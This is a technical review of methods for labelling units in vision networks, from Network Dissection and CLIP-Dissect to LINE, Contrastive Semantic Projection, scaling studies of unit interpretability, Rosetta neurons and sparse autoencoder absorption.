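A search can only return words in its vocabulary, however fast it runs. Suppose a filter marks exactly the zebra crossings, which cover 0.5% of all pixels, but the vocabulary has "road" and no "zebra crossing". If roads cover 8% of the pixels, the filter is labelled "road" with an IoU of 0.06. If they cover 15%, the IoU is 0.03 and the filter counts as uninterpretable, even though it detects zebra crossings accurately.

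### What a low number of matches means

In *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, Freiesleben (2023) uses Network Dissection's results to argue that networks don't store human concepts in single units. On his reading, only a small fraction of units pass the 0.04 cut-off even in ResNet, which Bau and colleagues found to be the most interpretable network. Only about a quarter of the concepts in the dataset match any unit, and up to 37 units match "aeroplane".

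The first two figures depend on the concept list as well as the network. A concept may have no matching unit because it is a scene with only a few dozen images, or a colour whose score is capped by the activation threshold. If nobody labelled what a unit responds to, that unit may also go unmatched. People had found valid phrases for 194 of the 256 conv5 filters in a place-trained AlexNet, but only 99 pass the cut-off in MIT's list for such a network. The people saw only the strongest activations, so the two counts aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that many filters without a match still respond to something people can name.

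A longer vocabulary wouldn't reduce the 37 aeroplane units to one, so that figure is better evidence for Freiesleben's view. More specific labels, such as "tail fin" or "aeroplane on a runway", might show that the units respond to different things.

Adding words to the vocabulary takes a lot of work when each one needs outlines in many images. It is harder in medicine, because Broden's everyday photographs contain no tumours, and research on brain tumour networks needs scans with the swelling and dead tissue marked. One recent study of skin cancer started with a vocabulary of eight diagnoses for 64 units, so it had to generate more labels to describe most of the units specifically.

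### Different pictures, different labels

A unit's label can also depend on the images used to assign it. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues took a ResNet18 trained on places and labelled 123 of its units twice, once with ADE20K and once with Pascal, which are both part of Broden. The two labels were very different for 60 of the units.

| Unit | Label and IoU with ADE20K | Label and IoU with Pascal |
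|---|---|---|
| 386 | autobus, 0.067 | bus, 0.200 |
| 435 | runway, 0.071 | airplane, 0.189 |
| 239 | pool table, 0.069 | horse, 0.171 |
| 257 | tent, 0.042 | bus, 0.279 |
| 446 | pool table, 0.193 | TV, 0.086 |

Ramaswamy and colleagues found that a unit's label from one collection usually scored below 0.04 on the other, which makes it less likely that a single unit responds to both pool tables and horses, for example. Unit 386 has a different problem, because it is labelled as responding to buses with both collections but scores three times higher on Pascal. If buses cover more of Pascal's pixels, the maximum possible score is also higher there, which could account for much of the difference.

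Concept vectors also changed with the image collection. For 32 concepts, the team trained one vector on each collection to separate images with the concept from images without it. The vectors worked well on their own collections, with average AUCs of 0.92 and 0.88, but the two vectors for each concept had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. Each vector can reflect whatever else tends to appear with the concept in its own collection. The collections also differ a lot in content, with dogs appearing in 12% of Pascal's images and 0.5% of ADE20K's.

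Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probing a network with images similar to those it was trained on. They acknowledge that this is difficult because few large datasets have concept labels.

### Hard concepts and long lists

An explanation such as "the network recognises a bathroom by its toilet and bathtub" assumes that the network can recognise toilets and bathtubs at least as easily as bathrooms. To test this, Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted linear classifiers for Broden's concepts to the features of a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet. They scored the results by average precision, adjusted as if all concepts and classes were equally common. The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts and 37.5% for the scene classes they are supposed to explain. For the bird dataset CUB, it was 2.3% for concepts and 65.9% for species.

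The team then looked at the five most important concepts in the explanation for each of ten random scene classes. Each explanation included at least one concept that was harder to learn than the class. For bathrooms, which scored 43.3%, all five concepts were harder, with scores from 39.9% for toilets to 9.6% for screen doors.

This comparison puts concepts at a disadvantage because the class scores come from a network trained to recognise those classes, while the concept scores come from a linear classifier added to a network trained for something else. Using features from a network trained on places made no significant difference. Small objects, such as a cup on a bathroom shelf, are also hard to detect from features of the whole image. But size isn't the only difficulty. In the explanation for "pasture", "cow" scored 63.7% and "field" only 6.8%, although a field usually fills far more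 of the picture.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also recruited 125 people online to test how many concepts an explanation can usefully contain. Participants marked which concepts were present in an image, then used the explanation to guess which of four classes the network had predicted.

| Explanation | Concepts in the image that people recognised | Median time per image | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
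| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 s | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 s | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 s | 63.6% |
| 10 example images, no concepts | not applicable | 11.6 s | 60.0% |

When participants chose between explanations of different lengths, 82% preferred 8, 16 or 32 concepts and 6% preferred 64. The paper concludes that 32 is an upper limit. This is reasonable design advice, but the limit is approximate, because the recognition task did not test more than 32 concepts and guesses were about as accurate with 32 as with 8. The limit applies to how many concepts a person has to read, so a program can still search 20,000 words and show only one.

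### Describing units with language models

MILAN, published in 2022, was an early method for labelling filters without a fixed list. Its developers collected human descriptions of units and trained a captioning model on them. For a new filter, the model generates a phrase describing the image regions that activate the filter most. The method gives higher scores to phrases that are more likely for those regions than for regions in general, which is meant to rule out phrases that would fit almost anything.

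CLIP-Dissect, from the same year, matches a unit's average activations to words using CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions that can score how well any picture fits any text. It needs neither outlines nor human descriptions. Users still have to supply the candidate words, usually the 20,000 most common in English, but they can add more without any human labelling.

Describe-and-Dissect (DnD) uses an image-to-text model to describe cropped image regions where a unit is active, then uses a language model to condense the descriptions into a label.

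These methods use other models instead of people to do the labelling, and those models also make mistakes. Researchers therefore need a way to check labels that no annotated dataset covers.

### Testing a label on generated images

*CoSy* (Kopf, Bommer and colleagues, 2024) solves this problem by generating pictures of the label. If a method labels a unit "submarine", an image generator produces pictures of submarines. *CoSy* then averages the unit's activations over each picture and compares them with its activations on a control set of ordinary photographs.

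CoSy reports two scores. One is the AUC, here the probability that a generated picture activates the unit more than a control picture does. The other is the mean activation difference:

MAD = (average on generated pictures − average on control pictures) / standard deviation on control pictures

Kopf and colleagues first checked whether networks respond differently to generated pictures than to photographs. They used output units of four ImageNet classifiers, because the correct label of an output unit is known. Generated pictures activated these units slightly more than photographs of the same class did, but the two sets of activations overlapped heavily. Average AUCs were 0.98 to 0.99 for correct labels and 0.44 to 0.49 for random labels.

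Kopf and colleagues then tested labels for hidden units near the end of six networks. INVERT and CLIP-Dissect mostly did well, with average AUCs of 0.73 to 0.96 and 0.78 to 0.95, while MILAN's averages were only 0.44 to 0.65. They say that MILAN tends to produce very abstract labels, such as "white areas" or "similar patterns", which are also hard for an image generator to draw. Its low scores therefore partly reflect the limits of the test, since "white areas" could score poorly even for a filter that does respond to white areas.

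These results also depend on the vocabulary. Kopf and colleagues gave CLIP-Dissect the names of the dataset's classes as well as the common English words. *LINE* repeats the test without those names, and CLIP-Dissect's AUC on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet drops from 0.95 to 0.87. The two tests used different samples of units, so the missing names may not explain the whole drop.

### LINE

LINE, a 2026 method, looks for words outside the initial vocabulary by trying them on the unit. It works as follows:

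1. It measures the unit's average activation on 50 photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The five best class names and five random ones form a scoreboard.
2. A language model reads the scoreboard and proposes a new concept.
3. An image generator draws five pictures of the concept.
4. The unit's average activation on those pictures becomes the concept's score, and the concept joins the scoreboard.
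5. After ten rounds of steps 2 to 4, the language model proposes a more general term that covers the three best concepts. The method scores this too, then returns the concept with the highest score.

One unit in a ResNet50 started with "pool table" at 0.88, "dumbbell" at 0.72 and "barbell" at 0.62. In the third round, the language model produced "weightlifting", which scored 1.46. No later term scored higher, and the final general term, "table-based exercise", scored only 0.66.

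The paper tests 100 units from each of six networks, including two transformers. On average, a newly generated concept beat the class names for 25% of units. The table shows the AUC, along with the correlation between a unit's activations on real photographs and the scores a separate image-text model gives those photographs for the unit's label. The paper includes the correlation because LINE and CoSy use the same image generator, which could inflate the AUC.

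| Method | AUC, all six networks | Correlation, all six networks | Correlation, ResNet18 (places) | Correlation, ResNet50 (places) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LINE | 0.95 | 0.047 | 0.051 | 0.036 |
| LINE, best initial class name only | 0.90 | 0.045 | 0.041 | 0.026 |
| LINE, three best concepts joined | 0.96 | 0.072 | 0.073 | 0.065 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 0.024 | 0.029 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 0.024 | 0.020 | 0.016 |
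| DnD | 0.76 | 0.041 | 0.064 | 0.057 |

The AUCs are high, but the correlations are very small. A correlation of 0.047 means the label accounts for about 0.2% of the variation in activation. The image-text model's errors lower all of these figures, so the figures probably understate how well the labels fit. Still, a label can identify pictures that strongly activate a unit but predict almost nothing about the unit's activations on ordinary photographs.

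The search for new concepts also helps much more with one measure than with the other. It raises the AUC from 0.90 to 0.95 and the correlation only from 0.045 to 0.047. In a ResNet18 trained on ImageNet, the best class name has a higher correlation than LINE's final label. (DnD's averages suffer from a bug in its code for transformers, but its results for the two place-trained networks don't.)

LINE depends less on its initial list than CLIP-Dissect does. When LINE's developers deleted 90% of the class names from the list, the AUC fell by at most 0.06, and in one case the search supplied 58% of the final labels. But the search can't find a concept that the language model never proposes or that the image generator can't generate. One unit is hard to describe, and the initial class names were unrelated to what it responds to. LINE labelled it "graduation attire", but its developers say the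 search never found the right concept.

### Contrastive Semantic Projection

Automatic labelling can confuse two things that usually appear together. If a unit responds to spider webs, most of the pictures that activate it strongly will also contain spiders, and a method that uses only those pictures may label it a spider unit. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) adds similar-looking pictures that activate the unit only weakly. Pictures of spiders without webs would show that spiders alone aren't enough to activate it strongly.

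The method takes the 30 images that activate a unit most and pairs each with its nearest neighbour, as judged by CLIP, among the images with below-average activation. CLIP represents every image as a vector of length 1. For an active image with vector a and its inactive partner with vector b, the method calculates

v = a − γ (a · b) b

where a · b measures how similar the two images are. With γ = 1, this removes everything in a that points in the direction of b. With γ = 0, it changes nothing. The method adds up the results for all pairs, giving more weight to images with stronger activations, and selects the candidate label whose CLIP vector fits the total best.

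The paired images can also help produce candidate labels. Bouanani and colleagues showed both sets to a model that describes images and asked what was present only in the active set. They then compared four ways of choosing a label, starting with about 21,000 ImageNet class names. The figures below cover 200 units per network and give the average activation on generated pictures of the chosen label, as a percentage of the unit's highest activation in the probe dataset.

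| Method | ResNet50, class names | ResNet50, new candidates added | ResNet101, class names | ResNet101, new candidates added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Semantic Projection (γ = 1) | 34.4% | 41.2% | 37.1% | 41.7% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 31.1% | 38.9% | 36.2% | 40.3% |
| Linear Explanations | 31.0% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 36.9% |
| SemanticLens | 28.2% | 34.1% | 35.3% | 39.8% |

Contrastive Semantic Projection extends SemanticLens, and Linear Explanations fits labels to the whole range of a unit's activations. Contrastive Semantic Projection has the highest score in every column, though some of its leads are smaller than the statistical uncertainty of about two percentage points.

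Improving the candidate labels helped more than improving the method for choosing among them. In ResNet50, the new candidates raised CLIP-Dissect's score by 7.8 points, while switching from CLIP-Dissect to the new method, with only class names as candidates, raised the score by 3.3. Even a list of 21,000 names lacked good labels for many units.

Subtracting too much can also produce the wrong label. One unit responds to elephants, and the paired images that don't activate it show other animals in similar places. With γ = 1, the method removed much of the information that an elephant is an animal and chose "elephant tree", a plant. With γ = 0.5, it chose "African elephant".

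The same thing happened in the skin cancer study, where pictures of different lesions look much alike. The average CLIP similarity between the active and inactive sets was 0.96. For such a pair, full subtraction leaves a vector 28% as long as the original, so the label depends on small and possibly irrelevant differences between the pictures. Using only the eight diagnoses, the average correlation between activations and label scores was 0.12 for the method with γ = 1 and 0.21 for CLIP-Dissect. With new candidates from GPT 5.2 and γ = 0.5, the method reached 0.25, the best result in the study. One unit that other methods had labelled as a type of close-up photograph turned out to respond to streaks in nails.

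### Too general or too specific

The papers disagree about which way automatic labels tend to err. Bouanani and colleagues say that using top-activating images alone makes labels too broad. *LINE* describes MILAN's labels as "overly crisp" and DnD's as too broad, while Kopf and colleagues found MILAN's labels too abstract. Kopf and colleagues have better evidence about MILAN because they give examples and scores, whereas *LINE* doesn't test it.

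Bouanani and colleagues support their claim with 600 candidate labels for 200 units. The describing model produced 390 distinct labels when given only images that activated a unit, and 529 slightly longer ones when also given images that didn't. More varied labels aren't necessarily more accurate, but the new ones also correlated better with the units' activations, by up to 18%, for all but one of the models tested.

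Contrast doesn't always lead to a narrower label. For a ResNet101 unit that responds to landscapes with several trees, the method first chose "cedar of Lebanon", which was too specific. Pictures of that tree activated the unit at only 7% of its maximum. Another method chose "outdoor scene", which was too general and reached 13%. A candidate found by contrast, "natural forest setting", reached 25%.

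LINE, on the other hand, has a built-in preference for narrow labels. The average activation over a general category is a weighted average of the figures for its members:

average for category = Σ (share of member) × (average for member)

The average activation for a broad concept can't exceed the average for the member that activates the unit most. One unit in a ResNet18 scored 4.79 for "great grey owl", 4.29 for "bald eagle" and 3.13 for "bird of prey", so LINE labelled it an owl unit. INVERT chose "bird of prey", which had the same AUC, 0.99. The general term that LINE tries at the end can win if the generated pictures happen to activate the unit strongly, but it seldom does. In a longer test with 20 rounds, it supplied about 4% of the final labels.

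CoSy doesn't correct this preference. Suppose a unit responds equally to all dogs and to nothing else, and the control pictures come from ImageNet, where about 12% of classes are dog breeds. Generated beagles would rank above the 88% of control pictures without dogs and about half of those with dogs, for an AUC of 0.94. Generated dogs of all breeds would also score 0.94, so the test can't show that "beagle" is too narrow. It does penalise labels that are too general, because pictures of many different breeds would score close to 0.5 for a unit that responded only to beagles. *LINE* acknowledges that CoSy's measures fail some of the sanity checks by Oikarinen and colleagues and may favour specific concepts.

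Correlation over ordinary photographs is a better test here because it also counts the pictures that a narrow label misses. On this measure, DnD beats LINE in both place-trained networks, even though its labels are supposedly too broad. Joining LINE's three best concepts into one label raises the average correlation by about half but barely changes the AUC. In Bouanani and colleagues' tests, Linear Explanations had the highest correlation, 0.28, compared with 0.24 to 0.26 for their own method. These results suggest that labels chosen for strong activation are often too narrow to describe what a unit does across its whole range. A unit labelled "great grey owl" may respond to birds in general, just as a filter for the whole sky can look narrower than it is when the activation threshold is tight.

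### Labels without locations

CLIP-Dissect, INVERT, LINE and Contrastive Semantic Projection all reduce a filter's activation map to one number per image. They can therefore label units in networks without activation maps, and they don't need outlines. But the label no longer indicates where the concept is. For example, a filter that responds to cows and one that responds to the grass under them could have similar averages over a set of farm photographs, and the same label might fit both.

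An image editor can recover some of this information. LINE used one to try to remove only the labelled object from pictures. The activations of two units fell almost to zero when their labelled objects, a volcano and a steam train, were removed, which is good evidence that the objects mattered. But the test isn't reliable enough to run unsupervised, because the editor sometimes left the object in place or changed other things, and a change in image resolution could lower the activation by itself.

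*Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* keeps the locations by automating the outlines instead. An open-vocabulary segmentation model, which can mark the region that matches any word a user types, produces the concept masks. The search for formulas then compares these masks with a filter's activation map, as before. Using a network trained on places, the paper compares this approach with human annotations and with a segmentation model limited to MS COCO's categories. Other open-vocabulary models gave similar results, which is reassuring, but the models could share the same mistakes.

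Differences in IoU between these approaches require careful interpretation because each filter is scored against a different set of masks. A higher score might mean that the explanation is better, or only that the masks happen to suit the filter.

Mask errors can change the IoU for a rare concept considerably. Suppose a filter marks 0.5% of the pixels, including all of a concept that covers 0.1%. With correct masks, the IoU is 0.20. Now suppose the segmentation model wrongly labels another 0.2% of the pixels as the concept. If these pixels lie outside the filter's region, the IoU falls to 0.14. If they lie inside it, because the filter and the segmentation model make the same mistake, the IoU rises to 0.60.

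The same error hardly matters for a sky that covers 20% of the pixels. A filter that activates only within the sky would score 0.0248 instead of 0.0250. Automatic masks are therefore safer for widespread concepts than for rare ones, at least under the tight threshold, but they don't raise the maximum possible score. For rare concepts, it would be sensible to have people check a sample of the masks, which takes much less work than outlining the whole dataset.

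## Single units in larger networks

Better labels and faster searches only help if a network has units that match something people can name. The extra units in a larger network could match more concepts, or most of those units could match nothing well. Early evidence favoured larger networks, but it came from counting detectors, and that count can rise even when the typical unit is no easier to match.

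### Counting detectors

Bau and colleagues applied Network Dissection to the last convolutional layer of several networks and counted the distinct concepts that had a detector. They found the most in ResNet, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet, and suggest that deeper networks allow more interpretable units. Depth can't be the whole explanation, since GoogLeNet has 22 layers but ranked below VGG-16, which has 16.

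Tripling the width of AlexNet's conv5 layer to 768 filters increased both the number of concepts with a detector and the number of filters acting as detectors. Beyond that width, the number of concepts with a detector levelled off.

Adding batch normalisation, which rescales activations during training, made AlexNet slightly more accurate (50.5% instead of 50.0%) but significantly less interpretable. Bau and colleagues suspect that batch normalisation makes it easier for the network to rotate its axes while learning. ResNet also uses batch normalisation but still ranked first for interpretability, so other differences must have outweighed any such effect.

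These counts don't adjust for the number of units. In MIT's lists for the place-trained AlexNet, conv3 has 101 detectors and conv5 has 99, but conv3 has 384 filters and conv5 has only 256. Detectors therefore make up 26% of the filters in conv3 and 39% in conv5.

A wider layer also has more chances to match each concept. Suppose every filter has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a detector for "car". A layer of 256 filters then has a 23% chance of containing a car detector, and a layer of 2,048 filters, like ResNet-152's last one, has an 87% chance. The wider layer would cover many more concepts even though each filter was no more likely to match one. If the number of concepts covered stays the same while a layer grows from 768 to 2,048 filters, the number of concepts per filter falls by more than 60%.

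### What people can predict about a unit

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, measured how well people understand randomly chosen units. They had two reasons to expect scale to make units easier to understand. A larger network has more units to represent its features, so it might need less superposition, and networks trained on more data make decisions more like people's.

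Each participant saw nine images that activated a unit strongly and nine that activated it weakly, then chose which of two new images activated the unit more. Guessing would be right half the time. In the basic version, the new images came from the two extremes of the unit's activations over ImageNet. About 30 people judged each unit, and the study tested at least 84 units per network.

| What varied | Networks compared |
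|---|---|
| Size | GoogLeNet (6.8 million parameters) up to ConvNeXt-B (89 million) |
| Width and depth | GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, WideResNet-50, DenseNet-201 |
| Type of network | ConvNeXt-B and the transformer ViT-B |
| Training images | ResNet-50 and ViT-B (1 million), and CLIP versions of both (400 million) |
| Resistance to deliberately misleading images | ResNet-50 with and without special training |

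People were right about 80% of the time for every network, and most differences between networks weren't statistically significant. No network did better than GoogLeNet, the smallest and oldest of them, while ConvNeXt and ViT did worse. Training on 400 times as many images didn't raise the average. In the two CLIP networks, later layers were clearly easier to interpret than earlier ones. This pattern was much weaker in the versions trained on less data.

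The 80% figure overstates how well people understand the units. For ResNet-50 and its CLIP version, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with new images that activated the units less strongly, starting at the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell sharply even there, and the units people had found easy didn't necessarily stay easy. People can therefore see what the images that most strongly activate a unit have in common and still be unable to predict its response to images that activate it slightly less.

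Zimmermann and colleagues consider the harder test fair because a unit's activations form a single smooth distribution, with no separate peak for the images that activate it most. This is only weak evidence that the unit responds to the same thing at every activation level. La Rosa and colleagues found filters that matched unrelated things at different levels, and activations for two unrelated things can easily merge into one smooth distribution.

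The researchers also tested whether a unit is easier to understand if its activation map has a clear local peak, or if the unit is active on few images. Neither property reliably predicted people's scores.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of adding units, because the larger networks also had different designs and training. It is a limited test of size because 89 million parameters is small for a modern vision network. It tests whole images rather than regions, so, like the human check of Network Dissection, it can't show whether a filter covers a whole concept.

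### Replacing the participants

Testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units this way would cost about $25,000. Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel (2024), in *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, automated the task with DreamSim, a model trained to judge how similar two images look to people. For each new image q, they calculate

Δ(q) = average similarity to the strongly activating examples − average similarity to the weakly activating ones

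If q⁺ is the new image that activates the unit more and q⁻ the other, the estimated probability of a correct choice is

p = σ(α × [Δ(q⁺) − Δ(q⁻)])

where σ is the sigmoid function and α a constant that sets how confident the choices are. The unit's score is the average of p over 20 pairs of new images. Zimmermann and colleagues chose α using 5% of the units that people had already rated.

The automated scores for single units correlated at 0.80 with people's scores. The highest possible value was about 0.82, because only about 30 people had judged each unit. The team then used the method to pick the 42 easiest and 42 hardest untested units in both GoogLeNet and ResNet-50. A new group of 236 people did best on the units predicted to be easy, worst on those predicted to be hard, and in between on randomly chosen units.

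Because scoring no longer required human raters, the team could measure the interpretability of more than 70 million units in 835 networks. More accurate networks tended to have less interpretable units, and the same trade-off appeared during training. A layer's position and width also affected how interpretable its units were.

In 2017, Bau and colleagues found that networks with more distinct object detectors also provided more useful features for recognising human actions. This is compatible with the other result, despite seeming to contradict it, because Bau and colleagues counted detectors, while the other result is an average. The comparison of 835 networks is far broader, but it relates interpretability to accuracy rather than to size. It also shares the main weakness of the basic human task, since the new images come from the extremes of each unit's range.

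### Neurons that recur across networks

An average can also hide two groups of units that change in opposite ways. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) report such a split in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They studied Rosetta neurons, which respond similarly in separately trained networks.

To find these neurons, they run the same inputs through two networks and correlate every neuron in one with every neuron in the other, position by position. They keep a pair only if each neuron is the other's best match. For vision, they compare a network that generates images with one that analyses them, on 50,000 generated images.

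They then fit the number of Rosetta neurons, R, to a power law in the total number of neurons, N:

R = c × N^a

The exponent a was between about 0.5 and 0.7 for both vision and language. Doubling the number of neurons therefore gives 1.4 to 1.6 times as many Rosetta neurons, but their share of all neurons falls by about 19% to 29%. The last two rows of the table apply these exponents to the whole range of sizes.

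| | Vision | Language |
|---|---|---|
| Families | OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and Pixio, each paired with image generators | Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5, paired with one another |
| Parameters | 80 million to 5 billion | 100 million to 30 billion |
| Neurons | 40,000 to 600,000 | 40,000 to 2 million |
| Growth in Rosetta neurons | 4 to 7 times | 7 to 15 times |
| Rosetta share in the largest networks, relative to the smallest | 26% to 44% | 14% to 31% |

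Having more neurons to choose from doesn't fully explain the matches. Untrained networks produced few matches, and the number did not grow steadily. When Dravid and colleagues scrambled the positions in one network of each pair, only about 20 to 100 matches remained.

The exact exponent is less certain. The fits are very close, but each vision curve has only three to five points, and the largest points use different image generators from the smaller ones. DINOv3 is an exception that shows no steady growth, so size alone doesn't guarantee more shared neurons. Its training keeps some internal statistics close to their earlier values, and Dravid and colleagues suspect this changes how features are organised.

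### Selective and mixed neurons

Dravid and colleagues measured selectivity in vision networks by showing GPT-5.4 the 20 images that most activated a neuron, with its activation maps, and asking whether a single visual feature explained all 20. They tested five sets of 100 Rosetta neurons and five sets of 100 other neurons at each network size. As the networks grew, the share of neurons with a single feature rose among Rosetta neurons and fell among the rest. The same split appeared in OpenCLIP, DINOv2 and the image generators.

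This would fit with the human study, which picked units at random and found no improvement. The made-up numbers below use an exponent of 0.5 to show how.

| | Smaller network | Larger network |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons | 100,000 | 400,000 |
| Rosetta neurons | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Rosetta neurons with a single feature | 60% | 80% |
| Other neurons with a single feature | 30% | 25% |
| All neurons with a single feature | 36,000 (36%) | 122,000 (31%) |

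The larger network has more than three times as many neurons that are easy to describe, but they make up a smaller share of its neurons.

GPT-5.4 is an imperfect judge. In a separate test on 100 neurons at a time, it predicted which of ten new images would activate a neuron with 79% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Its verdict also depends on how general a feature is allowed to be. Dravid and colleagues note that a neuron active on both cats and dogs has one feature if "mammal" counts as a feature, but two if only species count. The test uses no labelled regions, so it doesn't show whether a Rosetta neuron that responds to sky covers the whole sky.

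Dravid and colleagues used a different measure for language models. Each neuron makes the network more likely to produce some words and less likely to produce others, and they measured how strongly this effect is concentrated on a few words. Concentration rose with model size for Rosetta neurons and stayed close to zero for the others. In larger Pythia models, Rosetta neurons also responded more often to code and mathematics, relative to how common these were in the text.

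Dravid and colleagues used a single Rosetta neuron from a Pythia model to pick out JavaScript from a collection of code in several languages, with an F1 score of 0.98. A non-Rosetta neuron that also responded to JavaScript scored only 0.09, barely above the 0.06 for random selection. The gap is large, but it comes from one chosen neuron of each kind.

### Why the shared fraction might shrink

Dravid and colleagues explain the trend with a model in which features compete for neurons. They rank features by importance, so that the feature at rank r has importance r^(−β), with β greater than 1. Importance depends on things like how common a feature is and how much it helps with the task. Each feature gets an isolation score s, which is high if one neuron responds to that feature and little else. The network divides a total amount of isolation, proportional to its number of neurons N, so as to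 maximise

Σ r^(−β) × log(1 + s_r)

The logarithm means that making a feature cleaner brings less and less benefit. At the best division, a little more isolation must be worth the same for every feature that gets any, which gives

s_r = (r₀ / r)^β − 1

for features ranked above a cut-off r₀, and zero for the rest. Adding up these scores shows that the total grows roughly as r₀^β. Since the total is proportional to N, the cut-off grows as N^(1/β), more slowly than the network.

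With β = 2, a network with four times as many neurons isolates twice as many features. If r₀ rises from 100 to 200, the score of the tenth-ranked feature rises from 99 to 399. The larger network has more clean neurons, and those for its most important features are cleaner, but a larger number of less important features share the remaining neurons. An observed exponent of 0.5 to 0.7 corresponds to a β of about 1.4 to 2.

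In the model, breadth alone does not stop a concept from getting a clean neuron. A common and useful feature should get one even in a small network, and a rare feature only in a large network. Sky is common, but it gets a clean neuron only if it also helps enough with the task. The model accounts for both trends, but its assumption about importance is hard to check because nobody has a list of a network's features and how important each one is.

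### Units in vision transformers

All the neurons in the Rosetta study come from transformers, which don't produce activation maps in the way convolutional layers do. A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and turns each into a list of numbers called a token. With 16-pixel patches, a 224 by 224 pixel image gives 196 tokens. A researcher can rebuild a map for one unit by arranging its values from all the tokens in a 14 by 14 grid, in the order of the patches. Mikriukov and colleagues had to do this kind of rearrangement before they could fit concept vectors to transformers.

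Many vision transformers have a class token, which gathers information for the final answer, and some also have "register" tokens. These tokens don't belong to any patch, and Dravid and colleagues remove them before building the grid. The rebuilt map therefore leaves out anything the network stores only in those tokens. If two networks have grids of different sizes, the researchers enlarge the smaller one by interpolation.

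The choice of unit matters more than in a convolutional network. Each block of a transformer has a feedforward layer that processes every token separately:

m = φ(W h + b)

Here h is the token's current list of numbers, W and b are learned weights, and φ is a function applied to each result separately. The values in m are the neurons that Dravid and colleagues study. Like ReLU in a convolutional network, φ stops the network from mixing these values freely, which gives some reason to treat each neuron as a meaningful unit.

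Each block adds its output to the main list h without applying such a function to the sum, so a single coordinate of h may be no more meaningful than an arbitrary mixture of coordinates. Concept vectors largely avoid this problem, because if h is rotated, rotating the weights in the same way gives the same map. So the good fits that Mikriukov and colleagues found for transformers are not evidence that single coordinates are meaningful.

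In the human study, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel also tested only feedforward layers in their transformers, so ViT's weak results can't be due to the coordinates of h. Researchers could find out how meaningful those coordinates are by repeating the AlexNet rotation experiment on h and checking whether the number of detectors falls.

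## Learned concept dictionaries and what they do to general concepts

Because single coordinates may be no more meaningful than arbitrary mixtures, researchers can look for better directions before matching any to labels. A learned dictionary is a set of such directions, extracted from a layer's activations without labels. Each direction, called an entry, has a value at every position in the image, so it produces an activation map as a filter does, and researchers can then name it or compare it with concept masks. Learned dictionaries are now commonly used to study large vision networks, but they can represent general concepts poorly because the usual training method can favour an "animal" entry that does not activate on dogs.

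### From matrix factorisation to sparse autoencoders

Put a layer's activations in a table A, with one row per image position and one column per unit. Dictionary learning looks for two other tables whose product comes close to it:

A ≈ Z D

Each row of D is an entry, and Z records how active each entry is at each position. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) points out that several familiar methods solve this problem under different rules. K-means clustering allows one active entry per position. Principal component analysis keeps the entries at right angles to each other. Non-negative matrix factorisation allows no negative numbers, so each activation is a sum of parts that can't cancel out. These methods usually have no built-in way to learn from small batches, which is a handicap when one pass through ImageNet produces 250 million positions.

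A sparse autoencoder learns from small batches. It is a small neural network with an encoder, which turns the activations h at one position into entry values z, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild h from z:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The columns of W_dec are the entries, and there are usually many more of them than units in the layer. In the basic version, training minimises

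‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ z

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes activity, so most entries stay at zero. A TopK autoencoder drops the second term and instead keeps only the K largest values at each position.

A layer with two units could have a dictionary with the entries (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). At a position where h = (1.2, 1.6), the first two entries can rebuild h with values of 1.2 and 1.6, or the third can do it alone with a value of 2.0. Both reconstructions are exact, but the total activity is 2.8 with the first two entries and 2.0 with the third, so the loss is lower with the third.

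At another position, h = (1.5, 1.5). If the encoder takes the dot product of h with each entry, the values are 1.5, 1.5 and 2.1. With K = 1, only the third is kept, and the reconstruction is (1.26, 1.68). The squared error is 0.09 out of a squared length of 4.5, so 2% of this activation remains unexplained.

The sparsity rule also limits how much of a dataset the entries can cover between them. If K out of c entries are active at every position, the average entry is active on K/c of positions. For K = 32 and c = 8,192, that is 0.4%, close to Network Dissection's 0.5%. Because this is an average, a sky entry could be active on a fifth of all positions if other entries were active less often. The rule therefore sets no fixed ceiling on that entry's IoU, but at most 160 entries could each cover a fifth of the positions.

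### Splitting and absorption

A small dictionary might have one entry for dogs, while a larger one has separate entries for beagles, poodles and greyhounds. This is called feature splitting. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes it in terms of sets, with the broad entry's region roughly equal to the union of several narrower regions that barely overlap. The paper distinguishes splitting from absorption, in which the general entry remains but misses part of a more specific concept.

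Splitting "dog" into breeds lowers scores because each breed's entry matches only part of the concept, though the entries together can still cover all of it. Absorption is harder to notice because the general entry still looks like a good match.

Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, first showed the problem on artificial data with four features in 50 dimensions. One feature occurred 25% of the time and the others 5% each. When the features occurred independently, a dictionary with four entries recovered all of them. The team then made one of the rarer features occur only with the common one, as "dog" occurs only with "animal". The entry for the common, more general feature switched off whenever that rarer feature was present, and so missed a fifth of its cases.

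Absorption occurs because it lowers the loss function's penalty on total activity without making the reconstruction less accurate. Suppose "animal" and "dog" are directions of length 1 at right angles, and a dog's activation is their sum. Two separate entries rebuild it with values of 1 and 1, for a total activity of 2. A single entry pointing along the sum rebuilds it just as well with a value of √2, or about 1.41. In a TopK autoencoder, absorption frees one of the K places for another entry.

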